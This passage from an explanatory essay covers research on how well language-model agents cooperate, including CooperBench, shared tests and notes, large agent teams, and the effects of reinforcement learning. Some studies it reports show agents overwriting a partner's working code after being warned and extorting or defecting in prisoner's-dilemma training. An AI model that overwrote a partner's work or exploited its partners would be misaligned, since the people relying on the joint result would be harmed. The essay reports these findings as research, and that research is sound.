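GPT-5.5 agents working as equal partners succeeded only about 8 per cent less often than a single agent, compared with 42 per cent less often for GPT-5 in January. But the agents could also now fetch each other's code, and they ran on different software. On a subset of 50 tasks with simpler software, GPT-5.5's success rate still fell from 56 per cent alone to 42 per cent in pairs. OpenAI has released stronger models since May.

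In 32 per cent of the pairs of equal partners, both agents handed in identical code. According to the researchers, the agents fetched each other's work until both had the same feature and the other feature was gone.

Teams with a lead did better than a single agent, mostly because they shared a task list and notes. On about 50 tasks, the full team solved 31. It solved 20 without the task list and only 15 without the shared notes. Dropping the reporting rules raised the total to 35. Under those rules, the lead spent time reminding the member to mark jobs as done, so it seems that the burden of reporting can outweigh its benefits, as it did for Tambe's helicopters.

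In *CooperAgents* (June 2026), the CooperBench group tried a way to make agents' promises checkable. Two agents first worked one after the other, with the second starting from the first one's finished code. On 14 closely linked pairs of features, they solved five tasks, no more than a single agent did. The second agent often broke the first one's feature while adding its own. The researchers then had the first agent leave a short test of its feature, which the second had to keep passing. With the test, the agents solved eight tasks, and in all three extra successes the second agent had previously broken the first one's work.

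On another 14 pairs where this kind of damage didn't occur, the test didn't help. Agents solved eight tasks with it and nine without it. These are small samples from single runs. Teams that worked at the same time solved only two or three of the first 14 tasks, even when they exchanged tests.

### Teams of a thousand agents

These results seem hard to reconcile with what much larger teams have built. In February 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 agents working without active supervision wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The compiler could build the Linux operating system's core. In August, Google (2026) reported that agent teams using Gemini 3.7 Flash had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science.

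The best-documented case is the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform by researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere. The platform kept a graph of which theorems depended on which, and the agents used it to choose what to prove next. It also stored a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents could find and reuse each other's work.

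A Lean theorem works like a promise that anyone can check. Its statement specifies exactly what the proof must establish, and the computer rejects any proof that doesn't establish it. An agent can therefore build on a proved theorem without trusting the agent that proved it, or even knowing which agent that was. The Jinja agents, by contrast, had only each other's messages to rely on, so they could misunderstand each other about a default value.

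People supplied the overall route, a published simplification of Andrew Wiles's proof. A researcher also occasionally gave the agents instructions, such as to "push" a particular theorem. The agents did everything else, including choosing the next theorem and writing the proofs. But the failed attempts suggest that they couldn't have coordinated a project of this size without the graph. The successful team also inherited some work from the failed attempts, about 7 per cent of the final proof by Anthropic's count, so this wasn't a controlled comparison.

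In November, Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that a team of 1,000 Fable agents repeated the Fermat project in 30 hours. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* adds that humans intervened very little. The speed is weak evidence of how well each agent coordinated, because the team was also much larger. If the earlier "dozens" were 50 agents, the new team was 20 times as large and finished about nine times as fast.

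In another project, it is clearer who divided the work. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. Mediasat reports that the model coordinated more than 1,000 agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has a windowed interface, file storage and network drivers. The engineer set the goal and the model organised the team, but the team was still a hierarchy, in which one lead model directed agents that presumably accepted whatever task they were given.

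Companies choose which projects to publicise, while Khatua and colleagues counted failures as well as successes. Anthropic itself warns in *Building multi-agent systems* that developers often use several agents where one would do better. Even so, the large projects show that language-model agents can produce very large pieces of joint work when they have a shared record, a clear division of tasks and automatic checks. The original CooperBench setup lacked most of these aids. Human programmers rely on them at work too, but the human pairs in Khatua and colleagues' comparison did well without them.

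### Is reinforcement learning to blame?

In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Hao Zhu, a lead researcher on CooperBench, says the agents work together poorly because developers train models not to use language socially. The team recommends rewarding coordination instead. Rewarding coordination may well help, but CooperBench can't show that reinforcement learning caused the problem. Its five models differ in size, training text and many other ways, and the study doesn't compare any of them before and after reinforcement learning.

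*Coopshift* comes closer to such a comparison. It tests the Qwen-based model on the same 82 game configurations at seven points, from the original text-trained network to the end of the fifth round of reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that post-training, meaning all training after the initial training on general text, amplifies a problem with cooperation that they call the memory curse. But post-training includes learning from example responses as well as reinforcement learning, and the rounds always come in the same order. The mathematics round, for example, might have affected cooperation differently if the model hadn't already learned from human preferences.

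Reinforcement learning can also improve teamwork. In *CoRe-Code* (2026), researchers used it to train a planner, an agent whose plans help other agents write code. A measure called collaboration gain rose during training for all three models tested, which had between 4 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers interpret this as the planner coordinating better with the other agents. The result shows that a planner can learn from reward to write more useful plans, but this doesn't require a joint intention. A person can write good assembly instructions without having a joint intention with the people who follow them.

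Who an agent trains with also matters. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, from February 2026, studies the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always earns more in a single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) traces how cooperation can develop in three steps:

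1. An agent that plays against many different opponents learns to work out what kind of opponent it has and to respond in the way that pays best.
2. A second agent that trains against this one learns to exploit its responsiveness by extorting it.
3. When two extorting agents meet, each one's pressure pushes the other towards cooperation.

Agents that trained with a mixture of partners ended up cooperating, while those that trained only with one other learner ended up defecting. Both groups learned by reinforcement, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't determine whether agents cooperate. The cooperation in this game also depends on what each agent can do to the other, so it isn't evidence that either would keep an agreement once defecting became safe.

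Researchers could test this more directly by running CooperBench on a single language model before and after each round of reinforcement learning. They could then train two copies of the model further, one rewarded for its own feature and the other rewarded only if both features work. If the second copy kept more of its promises to an unfamiliar partner, the difference in reward would be a likely reason.

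### The four tests

Language-model agents can agree on a plan by discussing it, which none of the trained hunters could do. They do this unreliably, however, and may agree on line numbers while disagreeing about what the program should do. In CooperBench, each agent has its own feature to build and an instruction to avoid conflicts, which falls short of a joint goal. Some pairs may therefore have lacked a joint intention because they were given no reason to form one.

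Language-model agents are weakest at adjusting to each other. Wrong expectations about the partner were the most common cause of failure, even though the partner had usually explained what it was doing. Shared notes and tests help because the agent no longer has to rely on messages alone to keep track of its partner.

The experiments provide little evidence about persistence. The Fermat agents worked towards one theorem for 11 days, but the graph would have kept the goal in place even if individual agents had joined and left. In the GPT-5.5 teams, the member typically finished its feature after about two minutes and left, while the lead spent another two minutes combining the two features. The member resembles the chimpanzees that left once they had their reward, except that it had finished its assigned job. Researchers could ask the member to stay until both features worked, offer it another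 task halfway through, and see whether it left.

In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, agents can gain by letting a partner down. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that language-model agents cooperate less in such games despite their better reasoning, and that contracts, mediators, reputations and repeated play can help. But an agent that defects without having agreed to anything hasn't broken a commitment. To test whether agents keep commitments, the players would first have to make a promise, and the reward for breaking it would have to be large enough to tempt them.

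CooperBench agents were obliged to send a final update before stopping, but only because their instructions required it, as STEAM's rules did. They sometimes object to what a partner is doing. In one run, an agent wrote "WAIT" and warned its partner that adding a certain piece of code to both copies would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that piece. Its version was wrong and replaced the correct one, and the first agent's feature failed. Unlike Tsutsui's predators, the partner could receive and answer a complaint, but the complaint didn't change what it did.
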